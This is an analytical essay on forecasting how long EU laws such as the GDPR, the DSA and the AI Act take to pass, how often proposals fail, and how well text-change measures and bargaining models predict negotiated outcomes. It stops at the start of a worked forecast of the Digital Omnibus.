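On the day the Commission proposed each law, a forecaster could have estimated when it would pass by adding the average duration from the last complete term to the proposal date. EU Reporter published the 2014–2019 averages for each reading, so they were easy to find before the DSA and the AI Act were proposed. The table compares these estimates with early public predictions.

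| Law | Average available | Signature it implies | Error in months | Early prediction | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 21 months | Oct 2013 | +30 | Commission: agreement by end of 2012 | +36 |
| DSA | About 20 months | Aug 2022 | +2 | Freshfields: 18–24 months | 0 |
| AI Act | About 20 months | Dec 2022 | +18 | Commission: in force in second half of 2022 | +20 |
| AI Act | About 20 months | Dec 2022 | +18 | Freshfields: 18–24 months | +14 |
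| AI Act | About 20 months | Dec 2022 | +18 | Jones Day: 2–3 years | +2 |

The average time EU laws take would have been a more accurate forecast than the Commission's for both the GDPR and the AI Act, but only by six months and two months respectively. It would also have been more accurate than the forecasts that the DSA would come in 2023 at the earliest. It would have been less accurate than Freshfields' forecasts for the DSA and the AI Act, and less accurate than Jones Day's for the AI Act. No outside forecast is available for comparison on the GDPR, because lawyers in 2012 gave only minimum times.

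The average falls within the range of 18 to 24 months that Freshfields and Clifford Chance gave for both the DSA and the AI Act, so the firms may have been quoting the usual duration.

The base rate is more useful as a range. The middle 80% of EU laws take between roughly nine months and three years. A forecaster who gave that range for each law would have been right about the DSA, wrong about the AI Act by two months, and wrong about the GDPR by 15 months. Among the early forecasters in the record, only those who gave no upper limit allowed enough time for the GDPR.

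### Why unfinished files matter

The average time to pass a law is too low while slow laws are still pending, because it counts only finished ones. Four and a half years into the 2019–2024 term, the average for laws adopted at first reading was 15 months, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024). By the end of the term it was 17 months, because negotiators had rushed to finish old files before the elections. The average for laws adopted at second reading rose from 37 to 39 months over the same period.

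The same effect can make EU law-making appear to speed up. *Time to Decide* (Toshkov and Rasmussen, 2012) covers 899 proposals from 1999 to 2009 and measures how long Parliament took to vote its first-reading position. For laws that ended in an early agreement, the average was 10.9 months for proposals the Commission made in 2007 and 8.4 months for those it made in 2008. But when the researchers collected their data in 2011, 23% of the 2008 proposals were unfinished, against 5% of those from 2007. The slowest 2008 proposals were missing from the average, so the figures cannot show whether law-making had become faster.

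Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. They do not know how long those patients will live, but the method uses the fact that the patients lived at least until the end of the trial. Likewise, a proposal still pending after 30 months is known to take longer than 30 months.

For example, suppose the Commission has made ten proposals and lawmakers adopt two in the first year, leaving 80% pending. The Commission made one of the remaining eight only a year ago, so the second-year calculation excludes it. Of the other seven, lawmakers adopt four in the second year, leaving three. The estimated share still pending after two years is therefore 80% × 3/7, or 34%. Looking only at the six adopted laws would wrongly suggest that every proposal passes within two years.

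Researchers also use survival analysis to compare types of law. They estimate the hazard, which is the chance that lawmakers adopt a pending file in a given month. In the most common version, the Cox model, each feature of a law multiplies this chance by a fixed factor. Bressanelli and colleagues estimated a factor of 0.78 for directives, which set goals that each country writes into its own law. In any month, a pending directive was therefore about a fifth less likely to pass than a similar regulation.

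### A worked curve

A forecaster without the full data can approximate the survival curve from two published figures. Laws take 21 months on average, and a tenth take more than 36. A log-normal curve suits these durations because they cannot be negative and have a long tail of slow cases. It assumes that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The average of a log-normal curve is e^(μ + σ²/2), so an average of 21 months means that μ + σ²/2 = ln 21, or 3.04. If a tenth of laws take longer than 36 months, ln 36 is 1.28 standard deviations above μ, so (3.58 − μ)/σ = 1.28. Solving the two equations gives σ ≈ 0.53 and μ ≈ 2.90. The median, the time by which half of all laws have passed, is e^2.90, or about 18 months. It is three months below the average because a few very slow laws pull the average up.

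| Months since proposal | Share still pending | Chance that a pending law passes in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79% | 61% |
| 18 | 51% | 66% |
| 24 | 30% | 67% |
| 36 | 10% | 66% |
| 48 | 3% | 64% |

The last column is the most useful for forecasting, because people usually ask about laws that are already under way. For example, 30% of proposals are still pending after 24 months and 10% after 36, so a proposal still pending at two years has a two-thirds chance (20% out of 30%) of passing in the next year. On the day a law is proposed, the chance that it will pass in its third year is only 20%.

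On the curve, 17.4% of files are still in progress 30 months after the proposal, close to the 17.7% that Bressanelli and colleagues report for their files.

The curve fits much less well for very slow laws. It implies that only about 1% of laws take longer than five years. In the data, which count each file once for every month it is open, about 5% of the months come after a file's fifth year. This count gives more weight to slow files, but with the same weighting the curve still puts less than 1% of the months after the fifth year. Real files get stuck more often than the curve implies, so the two-thirds chance is too optimistic for a proposal that is already four or five years old.

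The curve has three other weaknesses. Its average of 21 months comes only from adopted laws, so it repeats the mistake of leaving out unfinished files, though the effect is modest because fewer than 5% of files are pending. The curve also treats urgent aid for Ukraine and a new code for AI as the same kind of law. Finally, it ignores the stage a file has reached. When negotiators struck their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, the proposal was 32 months old, and the curve would have given it a two-thirds chance of passing within a year. Anyone who knew about the deal should have put the chance far higher.

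### What speeds laws up or slows them down

Political scientists have argued about the speed of EU law-making since the 1990s, and for years they disagreed about basic facts. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, Golub (2007) examined four earlier survival studies and judged them all unreliable because of flawed methods. In Golub's own model, laws passed faster when the Council could decide by qualified majority instead of unanimity, and after new countries joined. They passed more slowly once Parliament had more power and when some governments held extreme positions.

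König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, rejected the criticism, which was aimed partly at König's own work. König pointed out that three effects Golub had found reversed when Golub re-analysed a slightly larger sample, and that Golub's later paper with a co-author contradicted further findings. Golub had studied directives, as the most contentious laws, but König studied every type of binding act, arguing that regulations had caused more disputes among ministers in absolute numbers.

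Researchers still disagree about whether new member states slow EU lawmaking. Lei (2023) reviewed the literature in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed* and found that some studies reported little effect and others a slowdown. If researchers studying the same decades cannot agree on a factor's effect, forecasters should not rely on it.

Several other findings are more useful:

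| Study | Files | What goes with faster laws | What goes with slower laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshkov and Rasmussen | 899 proposals, 1999–2009 | Amending an existing law | Directives; more amendments by Parliament |
| Kirpsza | 599 controversial laws, 1999–2009 | Urgency; approaching elections; trades within one proposal | Trades across several proposals; distance between the negotiators' politics |
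| Hurka and Haag | 889 proposals, 2009–2018 | Varies with the type of complexity and over time | Varies with the type of complexity and over time |
| Bressanelli and colleagues | 2,139 files, 1999–2024 | Response to a crisis; early mention by national leaders | Directives; long preambles; new EU powers; press attention |

The number of amendments is only weakly related to how long a law takes. In Toshkov and Rasmussen's model, 83 more amendments in Parliament's report were associated with a first reading only 10% longer. The three laws fit this pattern. Each drew thousands of proposed amendments, but they took very different lengths of time.

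Toshkov and Rasmussen mainly studied whether early agreements give lawmakers less time for debate. Across all their files, Parliament's first reading took about a month longer when it ended in an early agreement, but the difference vanished once they accounted for the general slowdown after 2004. Among 45 important and disputed laws, first readings that ended in an early agreement took about 50% longer than those of laws that went to a second reading. This suggests that a long first reading is normal for a controversial technology law and not by itself a sign that the law is in trouble.

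Kirpsza (2021) found in *Time is of the essence* that lawmakers finish faster before European elections. Parliament's own counts show a similar pattern, with 192 laws adopted in the last year of the 2009–2014 term, more than twice as many as the year before. The AI Act also fits this pattern, as negotiators reached a deal on it six months before an election. Kirpsza also found that bargains covering several proposals take longer than bargains within one, which casts some doubt on the idea that pairing the DSA with the Digital Markets Act saved time. The study covered only laws that had passed, so its results leave out proposals that failed or stalled.

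*Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union* (Hurka and Haag, 2020) distinguishes between the complexity of a law's structure, its language and its links to other laws. The three types affected how long legislation took by different amounts and at different points in the procedure, sometimes in directions the researchers had not expected.

### Do national leaders speed things up?

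Heads of state and government often name particular laws in the conclusions of their summits, as they did with the GDPR in October 2013. To test whether this helps, Bressanelli and colleagues read the conclusions of every summit since 1999 and found that leaders had named 305 of the 2,139 files at least once.

Proposals that leaders mentioned tended to be adopted faster, but mostly when the mention came early. The link was strongest in the first six months after the proposal, weakened after about a year and a half, and disappeared at around 30 months. After that, mentioned proposals were, if anything, adopted more slowly, probably because leaders tend to mention old proposals that are stuck, and their attention does not remove the cause of the delay.

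The GDPR fits this pattern in 2013, when the proposal was 21 months old and still 30 months from passing, but not in 2015, when negotiators met the leaders' deadline on a proposal more than three years old.

Laws that respond to a crisis pass much faster, whether or not leaders mention them. Proposals that the Commission lists as priorities in its yearly programme pass more slowly. Bressanelli and colleagues suspect this is because the Commission uses the list to push proposals that are already controversial.

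### Explaining is not predicting

These studies show which features of past files were associated with faster passage. Neither Bressanelli and colleagues nor Toshkov and Rasmussen tested whether their model could forecast files it had not been fitted to. A model can fit past data and still forecast badly, particularly when the estimated effects change direction from one study to the next.

Some of these studies also use information that forecasters don't have on the day a law is proposed. Bressanelli and colleagues measured press attention from proposal to adoption, and Toshkov and Rasmussen sorted files by the reading at which they finished. Forecasters do know on that day the type of act, the length of the preamble, whether the text creates new EU powers, whether it amends an old law, and the date of the next election. Responses to the public consultation are also available early, and Lei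 found that laws take longer when interest groups disagree strongly in those responses.

Even so, these early signs would not have correctly ranked the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act by how long they took. All three were regulations that gave the EU new powers and drew wide press attention. The Commission's proposals had 139, 106 and 89 introductory paragraphs respectively. Judged by preamble length, the AI Act should have been the fastest, but it took 16 months longer than the DSA. The laws did differ in how far governments agreed and how quickly Parliament organised its work, but these differences became visible only after some months.

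Forecasters can still use the estimated factors to adjust the curve. In a Cox model, the share of files still pending is the usual share raised to the power of the factor. For directives, with a factor of 0.78, the share pending after three years rises from 10% to 0.10^0.78, or about 17%. For a crisis law, with a factor of 1.78, it falls to about 2%. These corrections are rough because Bressanelli and colleagues also found that most of the effects grow or shrink as a file ages.

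### How many proposals fail

About one EU proposal in ten never becomes law. In data from 1999 to 2024, 260 of the 2,461 completed files (10.6%) ended in withdrawal or rejection. In the 2019–2024 term, the Commission withdrew 43 proposals while Parliament and the Council adopted 415, so withdrawals made up 9.4% of the total.

Parliament and the Council seldom vote a proposal down. Parliament rejected two in five years, on pesticides and on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean. More often a proposal stalls and the Commission eventually withdraws it, sometimes replacing it with a new version. A few remain open indefinitely, such as a 2011 proposal on public access to EU documents, which was still formally open in 2024 although Parliament had asked the Commission to withdraw it.

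Elections end fewer legislative files than observers feared in 2014, when some expected work on the GDPR to start again from the beginning. The Parliament elected in 2019 inherited 130 unfinished files. It continued work on 117, restarted three and asked the Commission to withdraw the other ten. The Commission withdrew eight of them.

The worked curve describes only laws that passed, so including failures changes it considerably. Suppose that one proposal in ten will never pass and that the Commission has not yet withdrawn any of these. Of 100 proposals, 37 are still pending after two years, of which 27 will eventually pass and ten will not. Lawmakers adopt 18 of the 37 in the following year, so a pending proposal's chance of adoption that year is about half, compared with two thirds when failures are left out. The chance of adoption within the next year falls to 31% for proposals still pending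 at three years, and to 15% at four. The true figures are somewhat higher because the Commission withdraws some failures early, but it remains true that the older a pending proposal is, the more likely it is to fail.

A mention in national leaders' conclusions is a better guide to whether a proposal will fail than to how quickly it will pass. Leaders had named only three of the 260 proposals that failed. About 1% of the proposals they named failed, compared with roughly 12% of the others. Leaders presumably name laws they already want, so a mention is probably a sign of support rather than the cause of success.

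### Two technology laws that never passed

The ePrivacy Regulation would have set rules for the confidentiality of messages and for cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 and wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. Parliament took nine months to agree its position. The Council took 49 months, eight more than it had taken for the GDPR. Trilogues began in 2021 but never produced a deal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, eight years after making it.

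Someone who relied on the curve for adopted laws would have estimated, every January from 2019 to 2024, a 56% to 67% chance that the regulation would pass within a year, and would have been wrong all six times. A curve that included failed proposals would have given a chance of about half in 2019, falling to 6% by January 2022. The trilogues then in progress would have justified a higher figure, but the forecaster would still have started by correctly expecting the regulation not to pass that year.

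The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win damages in national courts, for example by letting judges presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022. On the same day in February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw both the directive and the ePrivacy Regulation because it foresaw no agreement on either.

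The directive was only 28 months old, and about a fifth of the laws that pass are still pending at that age, so its lack of progress was a stronger warning than its age. CEC European Managers' *Pending legislation at the end of 9th term*, a set of slides from July 2024, lists 119 open files and marks the 52 on which Parliament had already voted its first-reading position. The directive is listed without a mark. By then, nearly two years after the proposal, neither Parliament nor the Council had a negotiating position.

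On the same day, the Commission had also proposed revising the liability rules for defective products to cover software. Parliament and the Council signed that law in October 2024, after 25 months. The two proposals differed in ways that forecasters could not have learned from durations alone. The product rules updated a 1985 directive that every EU country already applied, while the AI directive would have changed how national courts handle questions of fault, and many governments and companies doubted that they needed it once the AI Act existed.

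### Deals that the Council refused

A provisional agreement almost always becomes law. In the 2019–2024 term, 297 of the 415 adopted laws had gone through trilogues. Parliament's report lists six files, equivalent to about 2% of those 297, on which governments in the Council withheld their approval after a deal. Five of the six eventually passed.

| File | Deal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
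| Coordination of social security | March 2019 and December 2021 | Ambassadors turned down both deals; still pending in July 2024 |
| Bluefin tuna management | November 2020 | Ambassadors rejected it; new deal in March 2023 |
| Rights of platform workers | December 2023 | New deal in February 2024; ambassadors approved it in March |
| Companies' duties to check supply chains | December 2023 | Approved in March 2024, covering fewer companies |
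| Nature restoration | Before February 2024 | Parliament approved it in February 2024, the Council only in June |
| Trade with Ukraine | March 2024 | New deal within three weeks |

Four of the six refusals or delays came between December 2023 and June 2024, when the AI Act was also going through its final approvals. The risk to the AI Act that winter was therefore higher than 2%, though how much higher depends on how many other deals were awaiting approval then. These four files were delayed by three weeks to four months, while the two older ones were delayed by more than two years or never became law. The first social security deal failed two months before the European elections of May 2019, so an approaching election does not always force a decision.

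## How much the text changes, and models that predict the outcome

Political scientists have measured how much of the Commission's wording reaches the final law, and built models that predict how negotiators will settle a disputed point. Both could help a forecaster judge which parts of a proposal will become law.

### Where the words of a law come from

Laloux and Delreux, in *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving*, traced the wording of 278 EU acts adopted between December 2012 and December 2018. They included only acts that went through trilogues, to see how the institutions settle disagreements. The GDPR was signed in that period, so it is presumably among the 278.

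Their program first cleans the texts. It removes punctuation and very common words such as "the", and cuts the remaining words back to their stems, so that different forms of a word count as one. It then works in three steps:

1. It counts the words of the final act that are also in the Commission's proposal, and removes them from the act.
2. Among the words that remain, it counts those that are in Parliament's position, the Council's position or both, and removes them too.
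3. It attributes whatever is left to the trilogues, since those words were in none of the earlier documents.

| Where the word first appeared | Average share of the final act |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 62% |
| Both negotiating positions | 24% |
| Parliament's position only | 6% |
| Council's position only | 3% |
| None of these, so trilogue | 4% |

The researchers conclude that trilogues mostly combine existing texts and seldom produce new ones. They later repeated the analysis on 219 acts and again found that most of the wording came from the proposal and little from the trilogues. The proposal's share was lower when the institutions disagreed more.

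The shares also vary by subject. Acts handled by Parliament's regional development committee took 81% of their words from the proposal, compared with 53% for those handled by its employment committee. Directives kept less of the proposal than other acts did. An approaching European election made no difference, but acts agreed near the end of a Council presidency kept less of the Commission's wording. Negotiators struck the GDPR and AI Act deals in the last month of a presidency, so on this evidence both would be expected to keep less than the average law, even leaving aside how controversial they were.

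The small share for the Council is surprising, because other studies find that final laws are usually closer to its position than to Parliament's. Laloux and Delreux offer two explanations. The Council usually settles its position after Parliament and adopts some of Parliament's amendments, so those words count as shared. It also tends to want less change, so it deletes text more often than it adds it, and deletions leave no words in the final act to count.

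The first explanation does not fit the DSA or the AI Act, since the Council settled its position before Parliament both times. The second fits the GDPR well. In a thesis on how that law was made, Janciute found that national data protection authorities gained many powers that the proposal had intended for the Commission. She also treats the law's many national exceptions as a sign of how much control the member states kept. Part of that shift came from deleting powers proposed for the Commission, which a count of surviving words does not measure.

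A program that matches single words can also overestimate how much of the final law came from the proposal. It would count a clause written in trilogue as old text if the clause was made up of words like "provider", "risk" and "measure" that were already in the proposal.

### Counting edits

Another method compares two versions of a text directly by finding the minimum edit distance, the smallest number of word changes that turns one into the other. Turning "fines up to 2% of turnover" into "fines up to 4% of annual turnover" takes one substitution and one insertion, so the distance is two words.

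The standard edit distance, the Levenshtein distance, counts only insertions, deletions and substitutions. It handles moved text badly because it treats a paragraph that negotiators move to another article as a long deletion and a long insertion. Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, presented DocuToads, an algorithm that recognises such moves. They used it to repeat two earlier studies in which researchers had counted changes by hand, and got better measurements in a fraction of the time.

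Edit distance and word share measure different things. If negotiators keep every word of a 1,000-word proposal and add 500 more, the proposal supplies 67% of the final law's words. This matters for the AI Act because its text grew so much. Its preamble went from 89 paragraphs to 180, so the original paragraphs would be only about half of the final total even if all of them had survived unchanged.

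Rauh (2021), in *One agenda-setter or many*, calculated edit distances between 2,237 Commission proposals from 1994 to 2016 and the laws that followed. Rauh adjusted the distance for text length, so it runs from 0 to 1 and gives roughly the chance that any one word of the proposal will change. Proposals were more likely to remain unchanged if they were simple, if Parliament had little say, if an experienced Commission department had drafted them and if the departments had coordinated well.

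Laloux and Panning (2021), in *Why Defend Something I Don't Agree with*, studied the Commission's internal disagreements over 216 acts negotiated between 2012 and 2019. They expected a commissioner who had lost an internal argument to defend the proposal less strongly in trilogue. The evidence for this was mixed, but proposals that involved more departments were changed more, even after controlling for how far the initial positions of Parliament and the Council were from the proposal.

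Researchers disagree about whether trilogues themselves lead to more changes. In *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, Cross and Hermansson (2017) found that more amendments succeed when the institutions negotiate informally. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, argues that this result comes from how Cross and Hermansson grouped the laws. About 19% of the laws in Laloux's data were undisputed, so they needed no negotiation and barely changed. If a researcher groups them with laws that went through the formal procedure, trilogues seem to change proposals more than they do. When Laloux put the undisputed laws in a separate group, trilogues probably made no difference.

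The undisputed laws that caused this debate matter more to forecasters than the debate itself. Forecasters should treat these laws separately from disputed ones when estimating how much a proposal will change, because nobody expects a law on AI to pass without a dispute.

### Why word counts are a poor guide to importance

Hermansson and Cross defend counting words on the grounds that lawyers draft laws precisely and politicians fight over exact wording. They argue that trivial amendments rarely succeed because changing a legal text is hard. They still advise researchers to check that the changes they count are meaningful.

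An institution's text can be very similar to the final law even when its requests were ignored. Tacea (2021), in *A New Research Agenda*, scored 529 EU procedures in justice and home affairs by how similar each institution's text was to the final one. On a law about temporary protection for displaced people, Parliament's version was 86% similar to the version the Council adopted. But the Council had ignored Parliament's requests that protected people have access to the territory of member states and a stronger right to reunite with their families. The score was high because both institutions had left most of the Commission's draft unchanged.

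Tacea left out the final version in the Official Journal because legal linguists sometimes change the wording substantially after the political deal. A study that includes that version, as Laloux and Delreux's does, wrongly counts some of the linguists' corrections as the negotiators' work.

GDPR negotiators raised the age of digital consent from 13 to 16, which affected every social network with teenage users in Europe, and raised the top fine from 2% to 4% of turnover. Each change replaced a single number, so it would barely affect the share of words changed. A hundred new recitals, which only explain the articles, could account for most of the changed words without creating any duties.

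No one seems to have published what share of the words changed in the GDPR, the DSA or the AI Act individually. The closest work compares the texts by subject, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* does for the AI Act's proposal and final draft. Counting the articles and recitals in the published texts gives a rough idea of how much each law grew.

| Law | Articles in the proposal | Articles in the final law | Recitals in the proposal | Recitals in the final law |
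|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 91 | 99 | 139 | 173 |
| DSA | 74 | 93 | 106 | 156 |
| AI Act | 85 | 113 | 89 | 180 |

By this measure the GDPR changed least, but it took the longest, and all five clauses discussed earlier differed from the proposal in the final text. The AI Act grew most, and its new chapter on general-purpose models accounts for only part of the growth.

Counting changes in duties would be a better measure than counting changes in words. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI systems on American rulemaking, compares the obligations in the proposed and final versions of federal rules. The researchers listed the obligations and had a language model label each one as the same, modified, removed or added. The model processed 7,574 files for $28, so doing the same for every EU law of the past 25 years would cost little. The researchers told the model to choose "modified"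 when it was unsure, which probably inflates that category.

For the clauses in the earlier sections, the labels distinguish the laws more clearly than word counts do. All five disputed GDPR clauses are labelled "modified", while most of the DSA rules that forecasters missed are labelled "added". In the AI Act, the chapter on general-purpose models is "added" and the rule on live facial recognition is "modified". The labels do not measure importance, so someone has to judge what each change means for the companies and people it affects. For example, "modified" covers both a doubled fine and a small change to the wording on consent.

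The 62% figure is an average over words, most of them in passages that nobody disputed, so it does not mean that a given clause in a new proposal has a 62% chance of surviving. Forecasters are usually asked about disputed clauses, and for those it helps more to know what each institution wants.

### Models that start from what each side wants

Bargaining models use the positions of governments, Parliament and the Commission on a disputed point to predict the outcome. In 1994 the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Frans Stokman published a comparison of several such models on a small set of Council decisions. Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model, in which actors press each other with threats, did as well as the others or slightly better.

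A larger test followed in *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. Its researchers built a dataset, known as DEU, of 66 Commission proposals from the years when the EU had 15 members. Most covered everyday subjects such as health warnings on tobacco and student exchanges.

The data came from interviews with people who knew the negotiations well, many of whom had taken part in them. Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* describes how the researchers asked each expert to name the most disputed issues in a proposal. For each issue, the expert defined the two ends of a scale from 0 to 100 and placed on it every actor's preferred outcome, the existing rule if there was one, and the final result. The dataset also records salience, which is how much each actor cared about the issue.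 The 66 proposals produced 162 issues, an average of about 2.5 each.

For the AI Act, an expert might have used a scale where 0 meant allowing police to use live facial recognition only under the Commission's exceptions, and 100 meant banning it with no exceptions. The Commission would be at 0, most governments near 0 and Parliament at 100.

The compromise model then predicts the outcome as a weighted average of the positions:

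predicted outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

An actor therefore pulls the result further towards its position the more powerful it is and the more it cares about the issue. Suppose the Council has a power of 100 and a salience of 50 and wants a fine of 2%, while Parliament has a power of 30 and a salience of 90 and wants 5%. Multiplying power by salience gives the Council a weight of 5,000 and Parliament a weight of 2,700, so the predicted fine is (5,000 × 2 + 2,700 × 5) ÷ 7,700, or about 3.1%.

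Researchers usually measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, the share of possible coalitions in which an actor's vote turns a losing side into a winning one. The weighted average has a basis in theory. If each actor's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, the average is close to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no deal.

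### How accurate the models are

*Evidence with insight* by Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, the closing chapter of the 2006 book, ranks the models. *Power in the European Union* (Golub 2020) gives the size of the compromise model's errors.

| Model | How it predicts the outcome | Performance on the 162 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Average of positions, weighted by power and salience | Best; usually off by 17 to 27 points out of 100 |
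| Plain average | Average of positions, with no weights | About as accurate as the compromise model |
| Position exchange | Pairs of actors trade support on different issues | Less accurate than the compromise model |
| Challenge | Actors press each other with threats | Slightly better than the procedural models |
| Procedural | Actors follow the formal rules on who proposes and who votes | Worst as a group |

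Schneider and colleagues think the procedural models failed because ministers prefer to agree unanimously, even when the rules let a majority outvote the rest. Alliances also shift between issues, so a government in the majority on one issue has reason to make concessions because it may need help on the next. The position exchange model did worse than expected because many of the trades it predicted would have hurt third countries, about twice as much as other trades would have helped them. They attribute the challenge model's good result in 1994 to luck with a small sample.

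An error of 17 to 27 points is large. Someone who answered 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average if the outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, and by more if they clustered at the ends. A plain average does as well as models that use measures of voting power.

Golub suspects the power scores are the weak point. In study after study, countries with more votes in the Council did no better at getting what they wanted than countries with fewer, and Finland did better than France, Germany and Italy. Experts also disagree about power. When 18 of them rated the institutions on laws that Parliament and the Council make together, their scores for Parliament ranged from 44 to 100. Golub therefore used evolutionary computing, which improves a set of numbers by trial and error over many generations, to find the power scores that best fitted the 162 outcomes. The best scores differed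 widely from formal voting power and changed from one procedure to another. Scores chosen to fit past outcomes may do much worse on new ones, particularly when scores for 17 actors are adjusted to fit only 162 results.

Slapin raises a more basic problem with the experts' placements, which contain errors. To see how much this matters, Slapin simulated negotiations over 150 issues in which a simple procedural model was always correct by design, then added random errors to the positions and checked which model seemed to explain the results better.

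| Typical error in each position (points out of 100) | How often the correct model looked better |
|---|---|
| 2 | Always |
| 4 | 77% of simulations |
| 8 | Less than 2% of simulations |

The bargaining model performs best at higher error levels because it averages several positions, so some of the errors cancel out. The same effect makes Parliament look weaker than it is, because its position is a single estimate and so is less accurate than the Council's, which is an average of many governments' positions.

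A reply, *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013), ran simulations with positions spread more like those in the real data. It found that if negotiators had followed the procedural model, that model would have predicted best even with large errors, so the 2006 ranking probably stands. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, tested a new model on EU data and reported that it predicted better than its competitors in most tests. Unlike the compromise model, it gives a range around each prediction, which is useful to anyone who has to state a probability. But it needs a computer program and more information than the plain average, which anyone can calculate from three published documents.

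Another reason for caution about all these results is that the experts who estimated the actors' positions also reported the outcome, so they knew at least part of it when they made their estimates. An expert who remembers that a government lost may recall its position as more extreme than it was. A forecaster has to estimate positions before the deal and will probably make different errors.

### The model applied to two sets of fines

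The maximum fines in the GDPR and the AI Act are a good test of models that predict the outcome, because the institutions' positions are public numbers and don't have to be estimated. For the GDPR, the Commission proposed a cap of 2% of worldwide turnover, Parliament 5% and the Council 2%. Weighting the three equally gives 3%, but the final law set the cap at 4%.

Each law also has a cap in euros, and the higher of the two applies. The table treats each cap as a separate issue and gives errors in points on a scale where the Commission's and Council's figure is 0 and Parliament's is 100.

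| Cap | Commission | Parliament | Council | Prediction with equal weights | Final law | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, share of turnover | 2% | 5% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 33 |
| GDPR, fixed amount | €1m | €100m | €1m | €34m | €20m | 14 |
| AI Act, share of turnover | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6.3% | 7% | 67 |
| AI Act, fixed amount | €30m | €40m | €30m | €33m | €35m | 17 |

The average error is 33 points, which is worse than usual for the model. This is partly because it gives the Commission the same weight as Parliament and the Council, although the Commission has no vote on the deal. The midpoint between Parliament and the Council would have given errors of 17, 31, 50 and 0, or 24 points on average, which is within the model's usual range. Four numbers from two laws are weak evidence, but the midpoint is simpler and at least as good for a first estimate.

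The size of an error also depends on where the scale begins. Before the GDPR there was no EU-wide cap on fines, so an expert could reasonably have set 0 at no fine and 100 at 5% of turnover. The one-percentage-point error would then be 20 points instead of 33. Errors in points are therefore comparable only between issues that experts scaled the same way.

For the formula to give 4%, Parliament's weight would have to be four times the Commission's and four times the Council's, or twice the Council's if only Parliament and the Council count. Few researchers would give Parliament so much power. According to Golub, formal voting rules make it nearly half as strong as the Council, and one search through 1,681 combinations of power scores pointed to a higher figure. Slapin reports that later work by Thomson put it at no more than 30% of the Council's power. At 30%, with only those two institutions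 counted, Parliament would have to care almost seven times as much as the Council about the turnover cap for the formula to give 4%.

The fixed amount in the same clause gives the opposite result, because Parliament's weight would have to be about half that of each of the other two institutions to get €20 million. No single value for Parliament's power fits both halves of the clause, so salience would have to be about eight times higher for one half than for the other.

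A plausible explanation is that Parliament mostly wanted to deter the largest internet companies, while governments worried more about smaller firms. For a company with more than €500 million in yearly turnover, 4% comes to more than €20 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine, and Parliament got two thirds of what it asked for on that figure. For smaller firms the fixed amount sets the maximum, and there Parliament got only a fifth of what it asked for. Negotiators can trade one half of a clause for the other in this way, but the compromise model calculates each issue on its own. The AI Act followed the same pattern, with Parliament getting its full 7% but only half of the increase it wanted in the fixed amount.

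### What the models cannot foresee

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest positions, but negotiators sometimes settle outside that range. For the GDPR's age of digital consent, 13 was the only figure in any of the three positions, so any weights would have given 13, but negotiators chose 16.

The average can also be hard to interpret when the choice is between two options. For live facial recognition, equal weights give a result a third of the way from the Commission's exceptions to a full ban, which matches neither option. The forecast is still useful as a rough guide, because it puts the outcome nearer to the governments' position than to Parliament's, as happened in the AI Act.

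The more serious limit is that the model takes the list of issues as given, and the experts named those issues after the negotiators had revealed them. A forecaster listing the issues for the AI Act in April 2021 would probably have included facial recognition, the definition of AI and the size of the fines, but not general-purpose AI, because no institution had a position on it. By the summer of 2023 the forecaster could have added it, with the Council's light duties at one end and Parliament's article at the other, and the midpoint would have described the final chapter fairly well. But the list would still have lacked the threshold based on computing power, and no list made before February 2022 would have included the DSA's crisis mechanism.

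If about 4% of a typical law's words first appear in trilogue, a law of 50,000 words would have around 2,000 new ones, enough for several articles. A law that negotiators fight over could have more. These counts don't distinguish words that create new duties from words that only join two existing texts together.

Data for technology laws is improving. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *The DEUIII Dataset on Legislative Decision-Making in the European Union* extends the original project to 141 laws from 1999 to 2019. *A step back to look ahead* (Perarnaud, 2021) maps which governments sided with each other on data flows and online platforms between 2016 and 2019. A forecaster could use these alliances to guess where governments will stand on a new proposal before they publish anything. The guess would be rough, because in the 2006 data a single dividing line explained only a third of the differences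 between actors' positions.

The newest dataset, *DEU IV* by Bicchi and Arregui (2026), covers Parliament's 2019–2024 term, when the DSA and the AI Act passed. It draws on interviews with 119 experts about 113 disputed issues and records the positions of Parliament's political groups, whereas earlier versions concentrated on the Council. If it includes the two laws, researchers will be able to test the compromise model on them with proper measures of salience and check whether Parliament really cared so much more about percentages than about euros.

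## A worked forecast of a pending EU law on AI or data

On 19 November 2025 the Commission made two proposals to simplify the EU's digital laws. One became the Digital Omnibus on AI. The other, usually called just the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. Parliament and the Council had not finished it by December 2026, so anyone can later check a forecast of its outcome.

The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a wide range of changes. The proposal would merge several laws on sharing data into the Data Act. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would no longer count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the people. Companies could train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that needs no consent. Fewer cookies would need consent, and users could set their choice once in the browser. Companies would report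 cyber incidents to a single EU contact point.

### Where the file stands
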